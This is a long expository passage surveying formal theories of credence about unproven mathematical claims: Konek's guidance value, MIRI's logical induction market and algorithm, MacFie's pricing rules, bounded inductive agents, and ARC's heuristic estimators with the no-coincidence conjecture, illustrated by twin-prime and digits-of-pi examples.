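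Staffel also argues that reducing incoherence makes credences a better guide to action, because it reduces the loss that an opponent can guarantee. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* (2022) disputes this with the case of Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving towards them would certainly reduce Joshua's error, but he would do better to keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. Moving halfway to either pair of coherent credences halves his neutral rate, from 0.3 to 0.15.

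The choice of path matters when Joshua has to act. Suppose one option pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, while another pays −1 and 6. By the known chances, the first is worth 3.8 and the second 4.6. With his credence of 0.2 in heads, Joshua chooses the second, but with any credence above 1/3 he would choose the first. Moving that credence to 0.5 would therefore make him coherent but lead him to choose the worse option. Konek adds that the slightly incoherent credences of 0.2 and 0.794 can be expected to guide Joshua at least as well as 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options whose payoffs depend on the coin, and sometimes better.

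Konek instead measures how far the choices that a credence recommends fall short of the best available ones, on average over the decisions a person might face. Under weak assumptions this measure is strictly proper, so unlike the neutral rate, it doesn't reward exaggeration. If it is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, incoherent people can always adjust their credences in some direction that is sure to improve both their accuracy and their decisions. Konek proves this for a claim and its negation, but doesn't defend the assumption that the measures are similar enough, and some standard pairs are not. Squared error is similar enough to the logarithmic measure, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, but the spherical measure, also common, is not.

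A small neutral rate limits losses only in proportion to the largest payoff at stake, so a person with a small rate can still lose a lot. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.01 in a mathematical claim that is false, so their rate is 0.01. A project would earn $200 million if the claim were true and lose $1 million if it were false. Their credences give the project an expected value of 0.01 × 200 − 0.99 × 1, or about $1 million, so they go ahead and are certain to lose $1 million. They would accept a possible loss of up to about $2 million for the same possible gain.

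## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit

Good, Hacking and Gaifman all allow a credence of 0.1 that an uncomputed digit of pi is a 7, but they also allow 0.9. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, looks for a principle that favours 0.1. It weakens the Dutch book test, so that credences fail only if someone with limited computing power could win an unlimited amount by betting against them while risking only a limited amount. No algorithm can supply coherent credences in arithmetic, but the team found an algorithm whose credences pass this weaker test.

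### Sentences as shares

In an imagined market, each sentence of arithmetic has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. The price of a share on day n is the reasoner's credence in its sentence on that day.

Meanwhile, a slow program adds theorems to a public list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can read the list but should ideally set sensible prices for theorems long before they appear on it.

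A trader is a rule that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on that day's prices and all earlier ones. For instance, a trader might compare the prices of A and "not not-A", buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write out its strategy for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The amounts traded must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

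Many shares will not have paid out by a given day, and some never will, so the definition of winning can't depend on cash alone. An outcome assigns true or false to every sentence. It is still possible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on that day's list true. In any such outcome, a trader's worth is the sum, over all its trades so far, of

(number of shares bought) × (payoff of the share − price on the day of the trade)

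with sales counted as negative purchases. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, the sentence appears on the list on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day.

| Day | Shares held | Lowest possible worth | Highest possible worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5 | $5 |
| 100 | 100 | $50 | $50 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its gains have no limit. A trader exploits the prices if its possible net worth, across all days and all outcomes still possible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

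This definition also covers bets that nobody can settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every remaining outcome, so the shares are worth at least $10 together. The trader has gained at least $5 on paper, though none of the shares will ever pay out. If the definition counted only cash, a reasoner could give an undecidable sentence and its negation credences of 0.3 each without being exploited, since no buyer would ever collect.

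### How the algorithm finds its prices

The algorithm works out what the traders would do and then sets prices that give them nothing to gain. It has four steps:

1. Pair every computer program with every polynomial time limit and number the pairs. A program that doesn't produce a valid strategy for the day within its limit trades nothing. The numbered list then contains every efficient trader.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Shrink a copy's trades whenever they could push its losses past its budget in an outcome that is still possible.
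3. Combine all the copies into one firm. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars starts on day k, and the firm makes that copy's trades at 2^−(k+b) times their original size.
4. On each day n, find prices at which the firm's trades cannot gain more than 2^−n dollars in any outcome.

The third step needs only a finite calculation, because only n traders have started by day n and budgets above a certain size don't change their trades. A computer can therefore write out the firm's strategy in full.

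The fourth step depends on a fixed-point argument. Suppose the firm trades only one sentence, and at price p it buys 0.7 − p shares, where a negative number means a sale. An adjustment rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at that price. Starting from 0.4, this gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. At 0.7 the firm buys nothing, so the rule leaves the price unchanged. If the firm instead bought one share at every price, the rule would raise the price to the maximum of $1, and a share bought for $1 can't make a profit.

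With many sentences, the prices are the coordinates of a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. The rule moves each point of the cube continuously to a point in the cube, because the trades are continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a rule leaves at least one point unmoved. At that point, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it gains nothing in any outcome. The exact prices may not be fractions that a computer can write down, but some fractions are close enough to keep the gain below 2^−n dollars, and the algorithm finds them by trying one list of prices after another.

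Over all days, the firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. Now suppose some efficient trader exploited the prices. Its losses would be limited, so a copy with a large enough budget would make the same trades from the copy's starting day on. The firm would hold a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on all the other copies together, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

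### What the prices learn

The MIRI team derived all their main theorems from the criterion alone, so the theorems hold for any logical inductor. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would profit if the theorem were false.

The price of each sentence eventually settles. If a price went below 40 cents and above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. The settled prices are also coherent. If a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for it to appear on the list and then buy a share a day at a profit of 10 cents. If A and B excluded each other and "A or B" settled above the sum of their prices, a trader could sell "A or B" and buy both A and B.

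The price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, the next for at most 25, then 12.5 and so on. The shares would cost less than $1 in total, but in some outcome not yet ruled out each would be worth $1, so the trader's possible gain would have no limit. Because the price stays above 0, the reasoner can later adopt the sentence as a new axiom, and the prices conditional on it form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

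Other procedures also have coherent limits, including one that gives a theorem arbitrary values until it finds a proof. Unlike that procedure, a logical inductor can learn a pattern among theorems before their proofs appear. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and the axioms prove this for each input separately but not for all inputs at once. Let sentence n be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Writing down the sentence is quick, but running the program might take until long after day n. The theorem guarantees that the price of sentence n on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If that price were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one such share, wait for the list to confirm the sentence, make a profit of at least 10 cents, and then buy the next. *Logical Induction* compares this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas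 after checking many of them.

Prices also come to satisfy relationships among sentences whose truth is still unknown. On day n, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" for input n add up to nearly $1, even if nobody can yet tell which is right. The same holds for any linear relationship that a fast program can write down. Gaifman's local algebra would have required this only if the set contained a proof of the relationship.

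Calibration is more complicated. Ideally, about 80 percent of the sentences priced at 80 cents would be true. The theorem guarantees this if the proportion of true sentences settles, but it may never settle. The team give the example of a sequence that comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is assigned its own remote digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. But if the first three blocks are false and the fourth is true, 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences so far, or 90 percent, are true. If the fifth block is false, the proportion drops to 9 percent. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps coming back to the price.

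A reasoner could also appear well calibrated by cheating, for example by pricing some obvious truths at 80 cents to make up for bad guesses elsewhere. A stronger theorem rules this out. For every selection of sentences made by an efficient rule, which may use the price history, the average price must match the proportion of truths in the same sense.

### Digits of pi that look random

Let sentence n be "the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(3, 3) is 61 but Ack(4, 4) has far too many digits to write out. The sentences stay short as n grows. Each is true or false, and the list will eventually show which, but only long after day n.

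Suppose no efficient rule, even one that uses past prices, can pick out digits that are more likely than others to be 7. More exactly, whenever an efficient rule picks infinitely many of these sentences, a tenth of those it picks are true in the long run. The MIRI team call such a sequence pseudorandom with frequency 0.1, and prove that the price of sentence n on day n then approaches 10 cents.

Suppose instead that the price were at least 15 cents infinitely often. A trader could sell a share on each of those days and pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average gain of at least 5 cents per sale. To limit its possible losses, it would have to keep its bets small and avoid having too many unsettled at once, but its total gains would still grow without limit. If the price were 5 cents or less infinitely often, a buyer could do the same. The price of 10 cents therefore follows from the rule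 against exploitation and the assumption that the digits are unpredictable, whereas Good had to let the person judge the ten digits equally probable.

The theorem, however, applies to the whole sequence of digits, not to any single one. The criterion rules out repeating the same kind of pricing error indefinitely, but it allows any price for one digit for any finite time, because a logical inductor remains one however its prices are changed on finitely many days. A logical inductor could therefore price "the millionth digit of pi is a 7" at 90 cents for the first billion days before correcting the mistake.

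### Prices for sentences about prices

The language of arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the prices, so some sentences are about their own price. One example is "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price that day is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and buyers profit; otherwise it is false and sellers profit. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, there would be no stable price, so the definition requires the amount traded to vary continuously with prices.

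The price of this sentence on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. It comes so close that efficient traders cannot tell whether it is above or below that value, and the proportion of days on which the sentence is true keeps returning to 80 percent.

A logical inductor learns the right answers to more ordinary questions about its own prices. Its price today also comes to match the price it expects to assign at a chosen later date. This is the requirement that ruled out the faulty plan for finding prime factors, but a logical inductor meets it only approximately and in the long run.

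Logical inductors can also learn that their axioms yield no contradiction within a given proof length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of up to f(n) symbols leads from the axioms to a contradiction" approaches $1 as n increases. The price of the claim that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction does not approach $1, because Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove this claim if it is true.

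### Bad days and unknown delays

To get a computable method, the MIRI team gave up the guarantee of coherence on any particular day. In their example, a reasoner that hasn't yet learned how "and" works for sentences A and B might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent on day 17. Dividing the first price by the second gives A a probability of 1,200 percent given B, which their definition caps at 100 percent. A logical inductor could even price every sentence at zero on day 23.

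The theorems also don't limit how long the prices take to become accurate. For any margin of error, there is some day after which the price of sentence n on day n is within that margin of the right price, but that day may be arbitrarily late. Mercier and colleagues objected to values computable only in the limit because such values come with no rate of convergence, and the objection applies here too. The additional theorems make it less serious, because they concern prices while the answers are still unknown, but a user still can't tell whether that day has passed.

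The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it searches through lists of prices and checks each list against every combination of true and false. With 30 sentences and prices in whole cents, it would have about 10^60 lists to search and about a billion combinations to check for each. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, points out that the theory also sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources can do and provides no usable estimate of the computation needed for a given task.

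The MIRI team collected 17 properties that earlier writers had treated as marks of good reasoning about logic, and they count 12 as satisfied by their algorithm. One of the others is a version of the Gaifman condition, which no computable method can combine with coherence in the limit. The algorithm also lacks something Savage wanted, a way to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision.

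### Bounded loss instead of no loss

Abram Demski has defended the idea behind the criterion, which is to limit a reasoner's total losses instead of forbidding any sure loss. A Dutch book usually shows that a bettor is irrational only if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. Nobody calls a person irrational for losing to a bookmaker with inside knowledge of a horse race. It is hard to say what counts as inside knowledge when the bet is on the result of a calculation. If a person has measured two sides of a right triangle, and a bookmaker has used the same measurements to work out the third, the person's bets on the third side may be sure to lose. We could blame the person, since the length follows from what they know, or say that the bookmaker has an unfair advantage from having finished the calculation.

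Demski suggests that we stop looking for a sharp line between the two. People can learn to avoid logical mistakes as they learn to avoid factual ones, by losing bets and adjusting. Someone who keeps losing to the same bookmaker can infer that the bookmaker knows something they don't, whether about horse racing or geometry. On this view, a limited reasoner should avoid Dutch books that are easy to compute. It will sometimes fall for ones that are hard to compute, but it can limit how much it loses before it learns.

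This is a better standard for a limited reasoner than a ban on all sure losses, because an algorithm can meet it. But the limit can be enormous. In the MIRI construction, the firm gains less than $1 and the other copies can cost it at most $2, so the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, that is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. The actual gain may be much smaller, but the proof does not guarantee it. There is also no single limit that covers all traders. And a limit on total losses offers no protection in one large bet, which may be the only bet of its kind that a person ever makes. (Whether a loss that nobody could foresee counts against the bettor at all is a separate dispute.)

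### MacFie's fair bets

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) also treats credences about mathematics as fair betting prices, but its prices don't improve from day to day. MacFie considers a set of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm could answer, such as whether each number of a certain length is prime. This restriction ensures that every bet has a result. A set is necessary because the best price for a single question is the right answer, 0 or 1, and a program with that answer built in can print it in almost no time.

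In MacFie's model, a pricing rule takes any question in the set and returns a number from 0 to 1. To compare rules, someone has to specify how often each question comes up and how much time a rule may use. The best rule is the one within the time limit that has the lowest average error, measured by a strictly proper score such as squared distance. Suppose the questions ask whether randomly chosen remote digits of pi are 7, and no rule within the time limit can predict them. Always answering 0.1 gives an average error of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while always answering 0.9 gives 0.73. So 0.1 is the better answer immediately under this model, whereas the theorems about logical inductors support it only eventually.

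The advantage depends on the choice of questions. Mersenne's number belongs both to the whole numbers near 2^67 and to the smaller group of those with no prime factor below 135, in which primes are much more common. The model does not determine which group to use, and MacFie accepts that this makes the prices partly subjective. This is a problem for the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's prediction that papers will one day announce conjectures as true with a probability above 0.99999, since readers might reasonably disagree about the figure. Judging rules by their worst case would avoid having to specify how often each question comes up, but then the best rule is to answer 1/2 to every question, unless the problem can be solved exactly.

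MacFie also describes a market with only two dates. A seller first sets prices for all the questions, a buyer then chooses how much to buy or sell, and the answers determine the payoffs. In one version, each question is whether a given logical formula can be true. If a fast algorithm sets the prices for these questions, some fast buyer can gain more than a fixed amount infinitely often, unless P equals NP. Logical inductors avoid this result because the MIRI algorithm has much more time than any single trader and works out the firm's strategy before setting prices. When buyers and seller have similar computing power, even a limit on total losses may be impossible to guarantee.

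### From prices to choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, explain why an agent can't make decisions by combining a logical inductor's credences with utilities in the usual way. The agent needs to know what would happen if it took each option, including those it will reject. If it never takes an option, no bet on that option's results is ever tested, so a price that is far too low may never be corrected. Choosing at random now and then would solve this, but they don't think rationality should require it, since it can reduce the rewards the agent actually gets.

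Their theory replaces traders with hypotheses about what to do. The agent faces one decision after another, and each choice brings a reward between 0 and 1. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent makes its own choice and its own estimate of the reward. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
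- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take either a known sum, which varies from round to round, or a bet whose payoff is the next in a series of remote binary digits of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises that amount. The agent always receives what was promised when it follows this hypothesis, so it can't go on estimating less than the known sum. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so tests will not discredit this hypothesis either. Similar hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the agent must estimate at least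 the larger of 0.5 and the known sum. Since it can't overestimate on average, it must also earn that much. It can do so only by taking the bet when the known sum is below 0.5 and the known sum when it is above 0.5, with exceptions that become negligible.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides the agent's choice and keeps the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, so one that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for instance 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over the rounds, so it can always recover enough to bid again. The allowances for all hypotheses in a round total at most about 1.65/n, which shrinks towards zero, so they don't make the agent overestimate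 in the long run. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount would not be enough.

The theory can handle decisions in which the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice. In one example, option A pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice. Whichever option it chose, the other would be worth more, so it could not choose the better one. The inductive agent instead learns that A pays 0.5 and that B pays nothing whenever it is chosen, and it ends up choosing A almost all the time.

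Like logical induction, the theory applies to long sequences. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that an agent of this kind need not start with even odds on binary digits of pi, and hold that no theory could tell people what odds to accept on a single conjecture. They leave open whether a modified criterion could also guarantee the kinds of coherence that logical inductors have.

Their agents can also learn to cooperate with each other in games where each would do better by acting selfishly. In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) suggests a related use for logical inductors, in games between two programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program that cooperates only when it has proved that the other will do so must assume the other will refuse if it can't find a proof in time. A logical inductor's price for the sentence "the opponent cooperates"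 would give the program a degree of confidence to act on while it keeps searching for a proof. But the theorems about prices would help only with a long series of opponents that a fast program could describe, and they don't limit how wrong the price might be for one unfamiliar opponent.

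## Heuristic estimators: estimates justified by arguments short of proof

A logical inductor may assign any probability to a single question, because its guarantees concern long series of questions. But mathematicians often estimate a single quantity they can't calculate, and they can justify the estimate with arguments short of proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether such arguments could have rules as exact as those of proof. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such rules to understand neural networks well enough to predict their rare failures.

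### From proof checkers to estimators

A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments, and would always return a number, its best estimate of the expression's value in light of those arguments. A proof checker, by contrast, takes a statement and a purported proof, and gives no verdict on the statement unless the proof is valid. The estimator needs a set of arguments because a later argument can change its estimate, whereas one valid proof is enough to establish a statement. It wouldn't look for arguments itself, so the quality of its estimates would depend on the arguments people supply. Nobody has yet written a satisfactory general heuristic estimator.

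*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how a heuristic estimator should behave. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no reason to favour any digit, the estimator assigns each of the twenty digits 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so its estimate of Y is 90. A proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact value of Y.

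Most heuristic arguments also need a way to combine quantities. Write E[X] for the estimate of X. If nobody has given a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimator should use

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. For two events, it means multiplying their probabilities to get the probability that both happen. It holds only until someone gives an argument that the events are related. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in nearly this form in 2012.

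### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The prime number theorem implies that a whole number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over the numbers below a million gives an estimate of about 6,247 pairs. There are 8,169, so the estimate is about 24 percent too low.

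The events "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related through divisibility. Since x + 2 is odd whenever x is, both are odd with probability 1/2. Independence would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the estimate should double. Neither number is divisible by 3 only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. Independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate should also be multiplied by 3/4. For any larger prime p, the factor is (1 − 2/p) divided by (1 − 1/p)².

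| Divisibility taken into account | Correction | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,247 |
| By 2 | × 2 | 12,494 |
| By 3 | × 3/4 | 9,370 |
| By 5 | × 15/16 | 8,785 |
| By 7 | × 35/36 | 8,541 |
| By all larger primes | × 0.966 | 8,248 |

The final estimate is about 1 percent too high. It misses by 79 pairs, and a typical miss would be about 90 if the pairs occurred by chance at this corrected rate. The first correction was valid but made the estimate worse, moving it from 1,922 too low to 4,325 too high. Christiano and colleagues don't think any estimator could avoid this, since a true consideration can make an estimate less accurate until the others are included.

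The estimated number of pairs keeps growing as the range grows. If different pairs are also independent, there are infinitely many with probability 1. The claim that there are infinitely many is the twin prime conjecture, which was unproven when they wrote.

That probability of 1 accounts for chance but not for a relationship that nobody has noticed. The same reasoning gives 6,247 pairs of primes x and x + 1 below a million and infinitely many overall, again with probability 1, although the only such pair is 2 and 3. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the correction for divisibility by 2 is a factor of 0.

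### Fermat, Euler and a missed relationship

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much a heuristic argument can change an estimate. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. To estimate the chance that solutions exist, Christiano and colleagues treat "is an nth power" and "is a sum of two nth powers" as independent. For n = 4, they start with a 2.8 percent chance of any solution. Further considerations, such as small cases and common factors, move this estimate between 1.4 and 2.8 percent. For all exponents of 6 or more combined, the estimated chance is 0.005 percent. Before Wiles's proof, this was a good reason to doubt the theorem less for large exponents.

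For n = 3, the same method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but a search finds none. Under the method's assumptions, the probability of finding none was about 5 percent, which is suspicious but not decisive. There are none because a fixed formula generates every large solution from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are no solutions at all. This argument, which mathematicians found centuries before anyone proved the whole theorem, changes the probability from 1 to 0.

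The method gives a better prediction than Leonhard Euler's for a similar equation. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers, whereas the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, though very sparse. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### Six conditions on an estimator

Tao's presentation leaves it to mathematicians to judge when a heuristic argument applies. In order to replace that judgment with a program, Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

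1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. The estimate of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the separate estimates.
3. Anyone with a proof that a quantity is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
4. An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate unchanged.
5. The order of the arguments makes no difference, and neither does repeating one.
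6. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the estimates of X and Y.

The fourth and sixth conditions are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "reason" exactly. The conditions do not require logical omniscience, since an estimator must give 2 for the constant 2, but without an argument it need not give 4 for 2 × 2. They also don't fix every starting value. For example, they don't imply an estimate of 4.5 for an uncomputed decimal digit. That estimate comes from judging the ten digits equally likely, as Good did.

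Some simple estimators break these conditions. One returns the midpoint between the proven upper and lower limits on a quantity. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint estimate of AB is 1/2, and so are the estimates of A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four quantities always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2, which breaks the second condition. The sixth condition would make each estimate 1/4.

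The best general candidate in 2022 was cumulant propagation, which estimates the average result of a calculation on random inputs. The simplest version goes through the additions and multiplications in order and estimates the average of each result, treating the average of a product as the product of the averages. If z has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, this version estimates the average of z × z as 0, but the correct value is 1. A better version also tracks covariances, which measure how far two results rise and fall together, and uses the exact rule E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). Cumulants extend covariance to interactions among three or more results. The estimator tracks the cumulants specified by the arguments it is given and sets the others to 0.

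Cumulant propagation has all the properties except the third. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the estimator knows that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9. Nobody has told it Cov(X, Z), so it uses 0. Its estimate for the square of X − 2Y + Z is then

6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2

although no square can be negative. In fact Cov(X, Z) must be at least 0.62, so 0 was not a possible value. Pseudo-distributions, the basis of the sum-of-squares method, rule out this kind of mistake by definition up to a chosen degree, but they have no presumption of independence to select one set of values.

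Replacing every negative estimate of a square with 0 would violate the second condition and discard information the estimator already had. A better repair in this example is to assume that X and Z are related only through Y, which gives them a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an estimate of 0.42. For covariances, the repair requires a moderate amount of extra computation. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown.

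### Arguments chosen to mislead

Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts good heuristic arguments without also accepting bad ones. There should be some way to write out a good argument, such as the one about twin primes, so that once the estimator has it, no further arguments change the estimate much, even if an opponent chose them to mislead. Nobody has a general definition of a bad argument. But a large revision to the twin-prime estimate would astonish experts, so if further arguments can cause one, the estimator is probably flawed. A program could pass a test on any fixed list of examples by storing the answers, so the plan is to keep a private list for testing.

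Arguments can mislead even when they are all correct proofs. Of the twenty decimals in the earlier example, nine are above 4.5, and those nine add up to 60. An opponent who proves only their values moves the estimate from 90 to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, further from the true sum of 78. In this case someone else can correct the estimate by proving the values of the other eleven.

Some infinite sums allow no such repair. Suppose the terms of a sum shrink in size like 1/x^0.75 and their signs behave like coin tosses. The sum is then finite, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. However many terms the estimator has already seen, someone can still push its estimate as high or as low as they like by choosing which terms to show it next.

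Having two opponents take turns doesn't solve this. If the signs are replaced by +2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, each proof of a positive term raises the estimate more than each proof of a negative term lowers it, so the estimate rises without limit.

A sensible person who heard only about large decimals would wonder why. The estimator can't account for this selection, because it has no information about how anybody chose the arguments. Christiano and colleagues accept the limitation and regard the estimates as reasonable when nobody has hand-picked the arguments. They hope that only badly behaved quantities, such as these infinite sums, prevent convergence altogether. They say that finding the same problem with ordinary quantities would call the whole project into question.

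### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper adds a further principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. It resembles the requirement, discussed under Good's dynamic probability, that a person's probability should equal its expected later value. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The first formal version, called iterated estimation, is

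G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the example with decimals, an estimator given only the proof about √101 outputs 90.5. Its estimate of what it would output if also given the proof about √102 should be 90.5 too, even though that output will be 90.

The second version, error orthogonality, concerns other quantities. For any X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

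The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The equation means that the estimator finds no correlation between this error and its estimate of X. If it found one, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y, and the estimator should already have done that.

According to Christiano and colleagues, both versions have the same two weaknesses. A program might satisfy the equations just by recognizing questions about its own later estimates and returning its current estimate, without being any better at estimating anything else. The equations are also little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest case requires the estimator to estimate the output of its own program, which nobody has written yet.

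They therefore tried a version that replaces the estimator's own estimates of its errors with the actual average error over a specified range of problems. An estimate f of Y is accurate with respect to a quantity X if the average of (Y − f) × X is 0. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but it is not accurate with respect to c₁, because its error is 2c₁ and the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2. Anyone who knows c₁ can predict the error and correct it.

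This version makes it hard to combine arguments. Linear regression finds the best weighted sum of two estimates, which is accurate with respect to both, but it requires knowing how strongly they are correlated. The paper's first test case is the average product of several normally distributed quantities. The exact answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs, so it has three terms for four quantities and 654,729,075 for twenty. Each argument adds up some of the terms. Finding the correlation between two of these partial sums requires counting the terms they share. Christiano and colleagues prove that this can be as hard as counting the rows of a truth table in which a logical sentence is true, and they conjecture that no other fast method of merging estimates would be accurate either.

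They did find a method that merges the estimates approximately by sampling terms at random. It is fast unless some of the estimates are nearly redundant, and they left open whether any method is fast in every case. In a second test case, which involved estimating the permanent of a matrix, regression sometimes gave a negative estimate for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimate avoided that mistake but was not accurate. They concluded that judging estimators by average error was unlikely to succeed, so the principle still lacks a satisfactory formal version.

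### The no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic estimation assumes that when an estimate is badly wrong, there is an argument that would correct it. Gowers had proposed a similar informal principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason behind it. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed a surprising pattern in which odd primes seem to leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4. Heuristically, the two remainders balance out when one counts prime powers along with primes. Since the square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, more of the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3.

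The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns the idea into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit scrambles a string of bits so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit on strings of 3n bits counts as special if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each produces an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so one would expect about 1,024 such outputs. If the outputs were independent, the probability of none would be about 10^−445.

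The conjecture says that there is a fast program that reads a circuit together with a short piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every special circuit, some piece of advice leads the program to accept it.
- For at least 99 percent of random circuits, no advice does.

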